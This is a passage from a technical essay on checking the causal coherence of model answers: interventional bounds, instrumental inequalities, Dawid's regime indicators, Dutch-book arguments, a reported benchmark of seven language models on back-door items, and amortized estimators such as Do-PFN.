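Some answers still fail. Suppose a model predicts that technicians will slow-charge 90% of next year's batteries and that 80% of those will last. Then 72% of all batteries will be slow-charged and last, so P(kept | do(slow)) must be at least 0.72. If the model answers 0.6, no hidden factor can make its answers consistent. Tian and colleagues mention that violations in real experiments may come from feedback loops among the variables or from a poorly performed intervention, such as one with side effects. A similar problem can arise when questioning a language model. It might answer as if "someone orders slow charging" meant that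 resentful technicians also handle the cells roughly, so the question should rule that out.

Some knowledge of timing allows a stricter check. The factory makes a battery before anyone charges it, so an instruction about charging can't change which line it came from, and we can apply the limits within each line. P(kept | do(slow)) must be between 0.652 and 0.817 for newer batteries and between 0.100 and 0.611 for older ones. The weighted average of these intervals is the same 0.408 to 0.726 as before, so the model's overall estimate is no more constrained. But its estimate for newer batteries must now fall within an interval only 0.165 wide, which is narrow because the technicians slow-charged most of those batteries.

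### Why observations leave so much open

Different graphs can fit the same observations equally well. In one graph fire causes smoke, and in another smoke causes fire. Either can reproduce any observational probabilities for the two, but only the second predicts that filling a room with smoke from a machine would start a fire.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same conditional independences. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y, which both imply only that X and Y are independent given Z. If the variable at the start of each chain (X in the first, Y in the second) is a fair coin flip, and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error, the two models agree on every observational probability, including P(Y = 1 | X = 1)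 = 0.82. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 in the first chain, where X affects Y, and 0.5 in the second, where it doesn't.

For the same reason, the battery table could give 0.526 when its two groups were production lines and 0.598 when they were cell temperatures. Both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence, and no observational answer could count against either. Observational answers can show that a graph is wrong if an independence it predicts fails, but they can't distinguish a graph from its Markov equivalents.

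Bareinboim and colleagues prove a much more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. They sort questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining includes asking whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. For almost every causal model, the answers in one layer do not determine the answers in the layer above. If we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every causal model there is another that gives the same observational answers but different interventional ones.

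If some of the variables are correlated, we can build a rival model that fits the same observations by letting one hidden factor drive all of them. This keeps every correlation, but no recorded variable affects any other. If nothing is correlated, we can add an effect that observation won't reveal. Suppose half of the patients in a dataset received a treatment, half recovered, and the two were independent. The treatment may do nothing. But the same records could also come from a model with two hidden fair coin flips per patient. A patient gets the treatment only if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. In this model, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.75.

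The graph-free limits for this example are 0.25 and 0.75, and the rival is exactly at the upper limit, so we can't lower that limit without further assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a deterministic version of the problem, in which models share a history but differ under intervention, and measures how far one has to move from what was observed to resolve the difference.

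Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. But an equation that turns observational answers into an interventional one needs information from outside the observations, usually a graph, though not necessarily a complete one.

### Testing with one reliable piece of the graph

Suppose nobody knows how the technicians choose a protocol, but the laboratory flips a coin for each battery and, on heads, attaches a note recommending slow charging, which the technicians are free to ignore. We know that nothing else influences the coin, and we assume that the note can affect a battery's capacity only through the charging protocol. A variable like this note is called an instrument, and it allows for any amount of hidden confounding between charging and capacity.

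Now ask a model for four observational probabilities:

| | With note | Without note |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-charged and kept capacity | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Slow-charged and lost capacity | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The earlier limits apply to each group separately. P(kept | do(slow)) must be between 0.60 and 0.80 among batteries with a note, and between 0.15 and 0.75 among those without one. But a coin decided which batteries got a note, and the note makes no difference once someone has imposed the protocol. The probability must therefore be the same in both groups, which leaves 0.60 to 0.75. If we had ignored the note, the interval would have been 0.375 to 0.775.

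Sometimes the two intervals don't overlap. If the model had answered 0.45 instead of 0.25 in the last cell, the upper limit without a note would be 0.55, which is below the lower limit of 0.60 with one. No value of P(kept | do(slow)) would fit. The instrumental inequality is the condition that rules this out. For an instrument Z and every value x,

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

In the example, the sum is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, which exceeds the limit of 1. This limit follows from the inequalities of Tian and colleagues, because P(x, y | z) can't exceed P(y | do(x)) for any value z of the instrument, and the probabilities P(y | do(x)) add up to 1 over all values of y.

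The test needs only observational answers and works however badly confounded the treatment is, but it is easy to pass. A violation for slow charging is possible only if the shares of slow-charged batteries in the two groups add up to more than 1, so a rarely used treatment can never cause one. A failure shows only that the answers are inconsistent with the assumption about the note. A model might represent a note from management as making technicians more careful in general, in which case its answers could be coherent and the tester's partial graph would be wrong.

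### Checking interventional answers against each other

A tester can also ask a model about many different interventions and check whether one causal model could have produced all the answers. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks*, worked out what this requires when the graph is unknown but there are no hidden confounders. Three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

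- **Effectiveness.** If someone sets a variable to a value, it has that value with probability 1.
- **Markov.** Take two separate groups of variables and hold everything else fixed. The probability of a joint result for both groups equals the probability of the first group's part when the second group is held at its values, times the probability of the second group's part when the first is held at its values.
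- **Recursiveness.** Influence never runs in a circle. X "affects" Y here if imposing X changes the distribution of Y under at least one setting of other variables.

For the batteries, the Markov condition requires that the share of newer-line batteries that are both slow-charged and long-lasting equal the chance that technicians slow-charge a newer-line battery times the chance that a newer-line battery lasts if someone imposes slow charging. The condition holds, since the share is 0.652 and the product is 0.835 × 0.781 = 0.652. A hidden confounder, such as the cool storeroom, could make the two sides differ.

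If a model's answers meet all three conditions, exactly one graph fits them, and Tian and Pearl show how to find it. A variable's parents are the smallest set of other variables that, when fixed, gives it the same distribution as fixing all the others. So the tester can derive the graph from the answers and compare it with the one the model describes, without having to draw a graph or trust the model's description.

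With hidden confounders the Markov condition no longer holds, and it took until the 2006 paper to complete the list for that case. Effectiveness and recursiveness remain. Directionality joins them: there must be some ordering of the variables in which an intervention never changes the joint distribution of earlier ones. The last condition is the full set of inequalities from which the graph-free limit came. One of these lets a tester combine separate experiments. Suppose a model gives these answers:

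- if someone imposes only slow charging, 45% of batteries will end up in cool storage and last
- if someone imposes only cool storage, 40% will be slow-charged and last
- if nobody intervenes, 30% will be slow-charged, stored cool and last

If someone imposes both slow charging and cool storage, at least 55% of the batteries must last (0.45 + 0.40 − 0.30). Subtracting 0.30 avoids double-counting the batteries that would have had both treatments anyway. Tian and colleagues stress that this bound requires no assumptions about the causal structure, the order of the variables or the absence of confounders.

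Recursiveness needs more care to test. It requires that, of any two variables, at least one be unaffected by the other. Someone who asks about prices and demand will probably be told that higher prices lower demand and that higher demand raises prices. Both answers are sensible, but together they seem to violate recursiveness because the question didn't specify dates. Today's price can affect next month's demand, which can affect the price the month after, without forming a cycle.

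A complete check is feasible only for the smallest problems. An experimenter can leave each yes/no variable alone, set it to yes or set it to no, so two variables give 9 possible distributions and ten give 59,049. Testing a proposed graph can require fewer kinds of question. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove that several sets of local conditions are each equivalent to the truncated factorization, again assuming no hidden confounders. One set centres on pairs of variables with no arrow from X to Y. Changing X must not affect Y when all other variables are held fixed. In their example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. If rain, sprinkler use and wetness are held fixed, changing the season must not affect how slippery the pavement is.

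Ten variables give at most 90 such pairs, though each pair still has many possible settings of the other eight variables. Besides asking the pairwise questions, the tester must check that setting a variable's parents by intervention has the same effect on it as observing them at those values, that variables with no direct effect individually also have none jointly, and that each interventional distribution has the independences the graph implies. Still, "would Y change if you changed only X?" is one of the simplest causal questions, and it avoids conditioning on a collider.

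### Graphs from overlapping sets of variables

Another way to test a model against itself is to ask it for several graphs. Suppose a conversation covers only charging and capacity, and the model draws an arrow from charging to capacity with no hidden common cause. This graph gives a P(kept | do(slow)) of 0.598. In a second conversation, which also covers the production line, the model draws arrows from the line to both charging and capacity, and the probability becomes 0.526. Each graph would be acceptable alone, but they contradict each other.

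*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for causal discovery algorithms, which take a dataset and return a causal graph. Its test runs an algorithm on different subsets of the recorded variables and checks whether the outputs fit together in either of two senses.

Graphs are *interventionally compatible*, for a given joint distribution of the variables, if a single acyclic causal model could have generated that distribution and also matches every effect of one variable on another that the graphs identify. The model may include extra hidden variables. Graphs are *graphically compatible* if a single acyclic graph reduces to each of them when we hide the variables missing from that smaller graph. Hiding a variable in the middle of a causal chain leaves an arrow between its neighbours, and hiding a common cause leaves a two-headed arrow. The first battery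 graph above fails both definitions, since hiding the production line should have left a two-headed arrow between charging and capacity. In general, neither kind of compatibility implies the other.

If an algorithm's assumptions hold and it has unlimited data, its outputs will be compatible in both senses. Faller and colleagues call an algorithm's output falsifiable if, for some distribution, its graphs for different subsets are almost certain to be incompatible given enough data. They prove that the outputs of FCI and RCD, two well-known algorithms that allow for hidden confounders, are falsifiable under interventional compatibility.

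Not every algorithm is falsifiable. Faller and colleagues describe one that ranks variables by a simple criterion such as entropy, draws an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs are always compatible because they imply nothing that could conflict. A language model that added hidden confounders everywhere in every graph it produced would also avoid conflicts, so a tester should record how many effects can be identified from a model's graphs as well as how often the graphs conflict.

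An incompatibility doesn't show which graph is wrong. The algorithm may have returned the true graph for the full set of variables and a wrong one for a subset. Faller and colleagues argue that we still shouldn't trust the algorithm in that case, because either its assumptions fail or it had too little data, and it got the full graph right by luck.

In practice, outputs are incompatible so often that a yes/no verdict isn't much use. The researchers therefore score an algorithm by the share of variable pairs on which its graphs conflict, using Su and Henckel's test to decide whether two adjustment sets give different effects. They ran RCD on 100 simulated datasets that met its assumptions and still found many incompatible graphs. Because the data were simulated, they could count the errors in each graph. Graphs from datasets with higher incompatibility scores tended to have more errors, with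 a partial correlation of 0.52 after allowing for how densely connected the true graph was.

They also used the score to choose between two settings of RCD's statistical thresholds. The setting with the better score gave the more accurate graph on 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one on 28%. Most wrong choices came when the two scores were close. The score is therefore useful for choosing settings when no one knows the true graph, although choosing between only two is an easy version of the problem.

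On a real biological dataset, all four algorithms that Faller and colleagues tried did worse than in the simulations. Two had middling to bad scores, and those with good scores produced the most accurate graphs. Four cases can't establish much, and Faller and colleagues don't guarantee that a good score means a good graph or give a threshold for rejecting a graph.

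## How causal incoherence differs from probabilistic incoherence

Suppose a model gives these answers about a barometer. The mercury is low on 20% of days. A storm follows on 70% of those days and on 5% of the others, which comes to 18% of all days. The model also gives a 70% chance of a storm if someone drains the tube until the mercury is low.

The observational answers fit together, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. The answer about draining breaks no law of probability either, as long as the model gives a 30% chance of no storm in that case. But under the barometer graph used earlier, draining the tube can't change the weather, so the last answer should be 18%. The answers are probabilistically coherent and causally incoherent. (The reverse can't happen. A causal model supplies an ordinary probability distribution for each intervention, so answers that no distribution could give are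 also answers that no causal model could give.)

These answers would be coherent under a different graph, in which mercury causes storms. The earlier answer of 0.6 for P(kept | do(slow)) isn't coherent under any acyclic graph, because it is below the graph-free minimum of 0.72. Yet that answer doesn't break any probability law either. So the two kinds of incoherence differ in more than whether a check needs a graph.

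### Turning do(x) into ordinary conditioning

One can argue that there is no real difference, because interventional probabilities are just conditional probabilities in a larger model. The larger model has an extra variable that records how X got its value. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls it a regime indicator, F. For the batteries, F is "slow" or "fast" if someone imposes that protocol, and "idle" if the technicians choose. Then

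P(kept | do(slow)) = P(kept | F = slow)

P(kept | slow) = P(kept | charging = slow, F = idle)

and the do( ) has disappeared.

Pearl (2022) recalls in *Causation and decision* that he used the same device in the early 1990s. Statisticians were suspicious of causal language then, and he found it safer to introduce the do-operator through a variable with three regimes. He soon dropped the variable because the information needed to define it already came from the graph.

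Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), apply a similar idea to a dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it is evidence for, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would cause. Glymour and Meek argue that much of this dispute is about whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. In the earlier migraine example, "she eats a banana" and "she makes herself eat a banana" are two different events to condition on. According to Hitchcock (2016), one of their conclusions is that causal decision theory should be understood in terms of interventions.

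Strictly, F is a decision and has no probability. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) works out rules for independence statements that mix random and non-random variables. Dawid sometimes treats F as random for convenience, which is harmless if every conclusion is conditional on F. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that one such step doesn't fit Dawid's framework, but finds that his conclusions still hold.

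### Writing down the probability of everything

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, argue that causal questions don't require special tools, and object to the common claim in machine learning that they need special notation. Their rule is to write down the joint probability of everything in every setting of interest, including settings nobody has observed.

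Their example is a survey of headache severity, aspirin dose and headache duration. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so higher doses can go with longer headaches even if aspirin works. The researchers add a second copy of the three variables, for a world in which someone assigns the dose, and call the result a twin model. They assume that:

- severity has the same distribution in both worlds
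- given severity and dose, duration has the same distribution in both worlds
- the assigned dose doesn't depend on severity

The rest of the derivation uses standard probability. In the model, the expected duration under an assigned dose is proportional to dose^(−c), where c is the strength of aspirin's effect and can be estimated from the survey. If c is 1, doubling the assigned dose halves the expected duration, even where duration rises with dose in the survey data.

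On this view, the do-operator is "syntactic sugar", a shorthand for building the second world from a graph of the first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't want to abolish it, and they credit Pearl's school with many insights. They think the disagreement is mostly about the word "statistical", which Pearl applies only to the distribution of what was observed.

A probability distribution doesn't specify how it would change if conditions changed. Somebody has to judge which parts of it would stay the same under the new conditions. Suppose the survey had also measured prostaglandin, a substance through which aspirin acts, after people took the pill. Assuming that the assigned dose doesn't affect prostaglandin, just as it doesn't affect severity, would leave out the main route by which the drug works.

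### What the probability laws leave open

We can combine the barometer answers into a single joint distribution by adding a regime indicator for the mercury. We give its values any probabilities, say one half for "idle" and one half for "drained", and multiply each regime's distribution by that regime's probability. The resulting joint distribution yields all of the model's answers, including the 70%. This works for any answers that are coherent within each regime. The regime indicator therefore brings interventional answers under the laws of probability, but those laws don't constrain how one regime relates to another.

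The constraints come from independence assumptions about F. The derivation of the back-door formula starts from the law of total probability, which holds for any distribution. For the batteries, the remaining steps assume that imposing a protocol doesn't change the mix of lines, and that a battery of a given line and protocol does equally well whoever chose the protocol. These two assumptions correspond to the first two in the aspirin model.

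Even the limits that hold under every graph need a link of this kind. Dawid adds a variable for the treatment a person would get without intervention, which here is the protocol the technicians would have chosen. He assumes that intervening doesn't affect this variable. He also assumes what he calls distributional consistency, which here means that batteries the technicians would have slow-charged do just as well if someone orders slow charging. The minimum of 0.72 depends on these assumptions, and without them there would be no objection to the answer of 0.6.

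*Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (Bartels, 2026) keeps both the natural choice and the imposed one in the model, but still needs consistency and independence assumptions to connect the regimes. Keeping both choices does let testers ask an extra question. In the laboratory that recorded cell temperature but not production line, batteries that stayed cool and that the technicians would have fast-charged should have a 0.5 chance of lasting, whichever protocol someone imposes. Pearl's notation can't express this question because do(x) removes the natural choice.

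Pearl and Dawid disagree about where the assumptions come from. In a graph with only charging and capacity, an arrow from charging to capacity gives P(kept | do(slow)) = 0.598. If we reverse the arrow, imposing a protocol has no effect on capacity, and the probability is 0.51, the share of all 500 batteries that kept their capacity. Both graphs fit the same records. Pearl concludes that the graph must carry causal information before anyone adds F, so F is redundant. Dawid (2022), in a response also titled *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, says that he always starts from a graph that already includes F, never from a purely observational one, and he thinks he and Pearl essentially agree.

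Listing independences in Dawid's notation and drawing a diagram give the same equations, so the choice between them hardly matters for consistency checks. But Pearl does have a practical reason to prefer diagrams. After 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still can't tell from a list of independences whether he has left something out, and he never has that doubt about a diagram.

Causal incoherence seems to become probabilistic incoherence once a model has committed to the independences in a causal graph. For example, a model might answer that draining a barometer has no effect on the weather. In a probability model enlarged to include interventions, this means that the probability of a storm is the same whether or not someone drains the barometer. If the model later gives different probabilities for the two cases, its answers violate the ordinary laws of probability. But this conflict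 depends on the earlier commitment, and a model that holds a different graph hasn't contradicted itself. By contrast, giving a 70% chance of a storm and a 40% chance of no storm is contradictory under any causal graph.

### Can a bookmaker exploit causal incoherence?

A classic argument for the probability laws treats someone's probability of 0.6 as a willingness to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. For a conditional probability, the seller refunds the ticket if the condition fails. A bookmaker can assemble a Dutch book, a set of trades that loses the person money whatever happens, if and only if the person's prices break the probability laws.

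A model could get every observational answer about the 500 batteries right but give 0.598 instead of 0.526 for P(kept | do(slow)). Tickets on imposed charging are refunded if nobody imposes it, and tickets on the technicians' choices are refunded if someone does. Only one group of tickets counts for any one battery, and the prices within each group are coherent, so the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit.

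That changes if the model also correctly prices the components under imposed slow charging. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket on "the battery lasts", but its other prices commit it to selling a ticket on "newer and lasts" for 44 cents (0.558 × 0.781) and one on "older and lasts" for 9 cents. If the battery lasts, the model collects $1 and pays out $1, and if it fails, no ticket pays, so the model loses 7 cents whenever someone imposes slow charging. However, this is ordinary probabilistic incoherence, even though the bets concern an intervention.

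Without those extra prices, a bookmaker who trusts the graph can still profit on average:

1. Pick a battery at random, impose slow charging, and sell the model a ticket on its lasting for 60 cents.
2. Pick another battery at random and look up its line. Find a battery from that line that the technicians chose to charge slowly, and buy a ticket on its lasting from the model, for 78 cents if the line is newer or 20 cents if it is older.
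3. Before looking up the line, place a side bet on it at the model's own odds, sized so that the total cost of the second ticket is 53 cents in either case.

If production line is the only confounder, the two tickets have the same chance of winning, so the bookmaker makes about 7 cents a round on average without knowing any of the true probabilities. The bookmaker can still lose money in a single round, because the tickets are on different batteries. If the model's observational answers are right and it never revises its prices, the expected profit over 1,000 rounds is about $72, with a standard deviation of about $22. If there is a hidden confounder, such as the cool storeroom, the bookmaker may lose money on average.

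A Dutch book requires no causal assumptions, but the profit from exploiting causal incoherence is guaranteed only if the assumed causal graph is correct. Likewise, a failed causal check shows that a model is incoherent only if the graph is correct, whereas a failed probabilistic check shows it without that assumption.

### Within a regime and across regimes

We can now sort the assumptions in a causal graph by whether they connect regimes. Take the earlier instrument, the note recommending slow charging, and suppose that hidden differences in battery quality affect both charging and capacity. Dawid's account of instruments, applied to this case, has four assumptions:

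| Assumption | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The note is unrelated to battery quality | Within each regime |
| Given the protocol and quality, the note makes no difference to capacity | Within each regime |
| Imposing a protocol changes neither the notes nor battery quality | Across regimes |
| Given the protocol and quality, capacity doesn't depend on whether someone imposed the protocol | Across regimes |

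According to Dawid, only the assumptions that apply across regimes are specifically causal. The other assumptions still add constraints beyond the laws of probability, as does the requirement that two valid adjustment sets give the same number. A model's observational answers alone can violate these constraints, so a violation is evidence against the graph or the model, but not evidence that the model confuses observing with intervening.

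Checking probability laws within a single regime, observational or interventional, requires no causal graph, but checking structural constraints across regimes requires at least some assumption about what an intervention leaves unchanged.

A residual can mix causal and probabilistic incoherence. An evaluator can separate them by also asking the model for the components under the intervention, P(z | do(x)) and P(y | z, do(x)), and combining these into a third value for P(y | do(x)). The residual is then the sum of two gaps in log-odds. The gap between the direct answer and the third value is probabilistic incoherence among the model's interventional answers. The gap between the third value and the one implied by the observational answers is causal incoherence, because it compares answers across the two regimes. For a confounder with K states, the extra questions take another 2K conversations.

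Suppose two models both answer 0.598 directly, while their observational answers imply 0.526. Both have a residual of 0.29, but for different reasons. The first makes the mistake described earlier, putting the newer line's share under imposed slow charging at 68.3%. Combined with the correct chances for each line, that share gives 0.598, so the whole residual comes from crossing regimes. The second gives the correct share, 55.8%, and the correct chances, which combine to 0.526. Its component answers about the intervention are correct, so its residual comes from failing to average them properly.

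## Running the checks on trained models

The two models in the last example are invented. To run the comparison on a real model, a tester needs a fixed graph, a list of questions and a way to tell a contradiction from an unstable answer.

### A test, step by step

Potash's evaluation follows the whole procedure. For the battery item, it goes like this:

1. State the graph in the prompt.
2. Choose an effect that the graph makes identifiable, here P(kept | do(slow)), and a formula that computes it.
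3. Ask for the effect and for each term of the formula in separate conversations, five in all here, each with the same table.
4. Take the residual between the direct answer and the one that the formula implies.
5. Do it all again in other wordings.

The choice of items also matters, because almost any set of sensible answers will be consistent if every true probability is close to 0 or 1, or if the hidden variable or confounder hardly affects the outcome. Potash therefore kept only items whose target probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose outcome rates differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15 between states.

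We reword each item because we can't tell from a single residual whether a model contradicts itself or just gives unsteady answers. Suppose one model's residuals for an item in three wordings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another's are −0.3, 0 and 0.6. The average size is 0.3 for both models. But the first model's direct answer is above its implied answer every time, while the second model's residuals scatter around a mean near zero.

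Potash treats each residual as a persistent part, which is the same in every wording, plus noise. The variance across wordings estimates the noise. The persistent part then follows from

persistent² = (average residual)² − (noise variance) / 3

The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of their variance. The first model has noise of 0.10 and a persistent residual of 0.29. The second has noise of 0.46, and its persistent residual counts as zero because the formula gives a negative number. Three residuals are far too few for a reliable estimate, so in practice one averages both quantities over many items.

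Potash gave each prompt to a model only once, so the noise also includes any variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The three wordings differ only in how the question opens, for example "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that". A causal test should probably also vary the phrase that expresses the intervention, since a model that misreads that phrase will answer the wrong question.

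### Seven language models

Potash's preprint of October 2026 covers seven models and four families of item. In three of the families, the model has to infer a hidden variable from records in the prompt:

- In *source* items, one to three news sources have reported on a claim, such as whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each has a track record, and the hidden variable is whether one of them is careful or careless.
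- In *diagnostic* items, a machine has one of three faults, and an inspection log lists its symptoms.
- *HoVer* items take their name from a dataset of claims that combine several facts. A program replaced the real names with invented ones so that no model could answer from memory. The hidden variable is either the truth of the fact that links the others or the reliability of a source.

These items test the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z), with no intervention. They come in a full version, which gives every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses phrases like "usually" or "most sources are careful". The fourth family, *causal*, tests the back-door formula with count tables like the one for the 500 batteries, and has only a full version.

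Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts, built from 95 items. Most ran at their provider's medium reasoning setting, but Grok 4.7 ran at low, and GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro ran at high. The results below are in log-odds. The first three columns are average absolute residuals, and an asterisk means the 95% interval for the persistent residual excludes zero.

| Model | Causal (back-door) | HoVer, qualitative | All hidden-variable items | Persistent | Noise |
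|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.164 | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.030 | 0.307 | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.000 | 0.641 | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.047 | 0.438 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 |

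On the hidden-variable items, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, and Haiku by about 6. Gemini and GLM have the same average residual and similar noise, but only Gemini's persistent residual is clearly above zero. Averaging several answers from each model would remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's.

The persistent part mostly varies from item to item, and the small overall biases differ in direction. Haiku's direct answers tend to be higher than its implied ones by 0.14, and Gemini's tend to be lower by 0.11. A fixed correction would therefore not help much. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Within each model, the wording that prompted more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers than the others.

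Larger residuals went with larger errors. Across the hidden-variable items, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62 in every model. Part of this correlation is automatic, since the residual is a lower bound on the combined error of the direct and implied answers. But a tester can't just replace the direct answer with the implied one, because over all these items the implied answer was closer to the truth less than half the time in every model. Where the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answers had the larger average error for Gemini (1.68 log-odds against 1.25), while the implied answers had the larger average error for Haiku (1.41 against 0.89).

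### Two wrong answers about batteries

Five of the seven models had an average residual of at most 0.002 on the causal items. For DeepSeek and GLM, the higher averages each come from a single answer, and both answers are about the same item, which has 300 batteries:

| Production line | Charging | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Slow | 110 | 29 |
| Older | Fast | 3 | 20 |
| Newer | Slow | 22 | 35 |
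| Newer | Fast | 36 | 45 |

The correct interventional answers are 0.605 for slow charging and 0.275 for fast charging. DeepSeek answered 0.6735 for slow charging, which is 132/196, the share of slow-charged batteries that kept their capacity. GLM answered 0.375 for fast charging, which is 39/104, the corresponding share of fast-charged batteries. So each model answered an interventional question with the observational rate, to every digit it reported. Both models got all their component answers right, so the direct answer was each model's only mistake. The residuals are 0.30 for DeepSeek and 0.46 for GLM.

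DeepSeek got fast charging right and GLM got slow charging right, so the same mistake had opposite effects on the estimated benefit of slow charging, which is what a laboratory would care about. The true benefit is 33 percentage points, but DeepSeek's answers imply 40 and GLM's imply 23.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that current language models have mastered the link between observing and intervening and that their trouble lies with hidden variables. The causal part had five items, each with two effects to check, so each model answered only ten interventional questions in the main wording. Even if we treat the ten as independent, a model that gets them all right could still have a true error rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. The table's estimates of persistent residual and noise leave out the causal items. The study is also a single-author preprint.

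The comparison with 0.80 also mixes two differences. The causal items supply every count, while the HoVer items in that column describe the evidence in words and require a chain of inferences. Source and diagnostic items that state every probability are a fairer comparison, and no model's average residual on them exceeded 0.055. Full HoVer items were harder, with averages of up to 0.376. The back-door residuals seem to be low because the arithmetic is easy. Each component question needs one division, and a model that recognises the exercise can apply the back-door formula to the direct question, so that the direct and implied answers come from the same calculation on the same table. The test shows that the models can usually tell an imposed protocol from a chosen one and do the arithmetic, but not that causal estimates they form themselves would be consistent with each other.

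### When the prompt describes the causes in words

Testing that would require removing the table. The prompt could give the graph, state that newer batteries "usually" last and that technicians "mostly" give them slow charging, and let the model supply the numbers.

Potash's qualitative diagnostic items describe a causal structure in words but contain only observational questions. One example is a pump that may have a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake, where one fault is "rare as a cause" and usually lowers the outlet pressure. When words replaced the numbers, the models' average residuals rose from at most 0.006 to between 0.044 and 0.275 on diagnostic items, and from at most 0.055 to between 0.078 and 0.382 on source items. Back-door residuals might well rise by similar amounts, but that is a guess.

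Most benchmarks of causal reasoning measure something other than consistency. CLadder (2023) measures accuracy, and it is now mainly of historical interest because some frontier models score near its maximum. Its questions are short stories with few variables and a fixed list of symbols for them, so they are easier to turn into graphs than news articles or policy reports.

The study by He and colleagues of small models on CLadder separates two kinds of mistake. Some replies had the right graph but used P(y | x) where the question required P(y | do(x)), and one round of automatic feedback often corrected them. Other replies had the wrong graph or included a variable that wasn't in the story. Feedback helped less with these because the program that wrote it relied on the model's own graph. A numerical consistency test built on that graph can also miss errors in it.

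### Networks that learn to estimate effects

Besides language models, some trained networks take a table of observational data as input and return the effect of an intervention, without further training on that table. They are called amortized because most of the computation for inference happens once, during training. Most are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers trained on huge numbers of synthetic datasets.

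Do-PFN is a small example with 7.3 million parameters, which trained in two days on one graphics card. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, describe the training loop:

1. Draw a random causal model, with its own graph and structural equations.
2. Generate a table of observations from it.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same causal model and record the outcomes.
4. Give the network the table, the imposed treatment and the features that a case had before treatment, and train it to predict the outcome.

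The loop runs over millions of random causal models. The network is never given a graph, so it has to learn from the table when to adjust and for which variables. On more than 1,000 synthetic datasets from six graph structures, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had the true graph. Robertson and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to learn the effects of interventions from many datasets could not beat a baseline that simply conditioned on the treatment, even with only two variables.

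They also prove that the training brings the network's answers as close as possible, on average over the random causal models, to the true interventional probabilities. But they point out that this doesn't make every effect estimable. Many of the random models have hidden confounders, and the best the network can then do is spread its prediction over the possible outcomes.

No equation ties these answers to observational ones. Robertson and colleagues explain in a footnote that they write do( ) to show what the output approximates, and that the output is formally not the result of applying the do-calculus to an observational distribution. *DCD-PFN* (2026), a paper on learning graphs from data, calls this approach "black-box fitting".

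Even a perfectly trained Do-PFN could fail a back-door check. Suppose it is given the table of 500 batteries without labels and weights two graphs equally, one where the two groups are production lines and one where they are cell temperatures. The graphs imply 0.526 and 0.598 for P(kept | do(slow)), so the best answer is their average, 0.562. A tester who assumes the production-line graph would record a residual of 0.15, although the network gave the answer it was trained to give. The back-door check makes sense only for a model that can determine which graph to use. The limits that hold under every graph, 0.408 to 0.726 here, still apply to the average because they apply to each graph's answer.

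The answer also depends on which causal models the designers chose for training. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), existing causal PFNs differ mainly in this choice. Do-PFN trains on data from many causal structures. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) describes CausalPFN as learning only from datasets without hidden confounders. If the training data differ from the real process, the network's answers can be systematically wrong. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls this error prior-induced confounding bias.

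### One effect, four sets of columns

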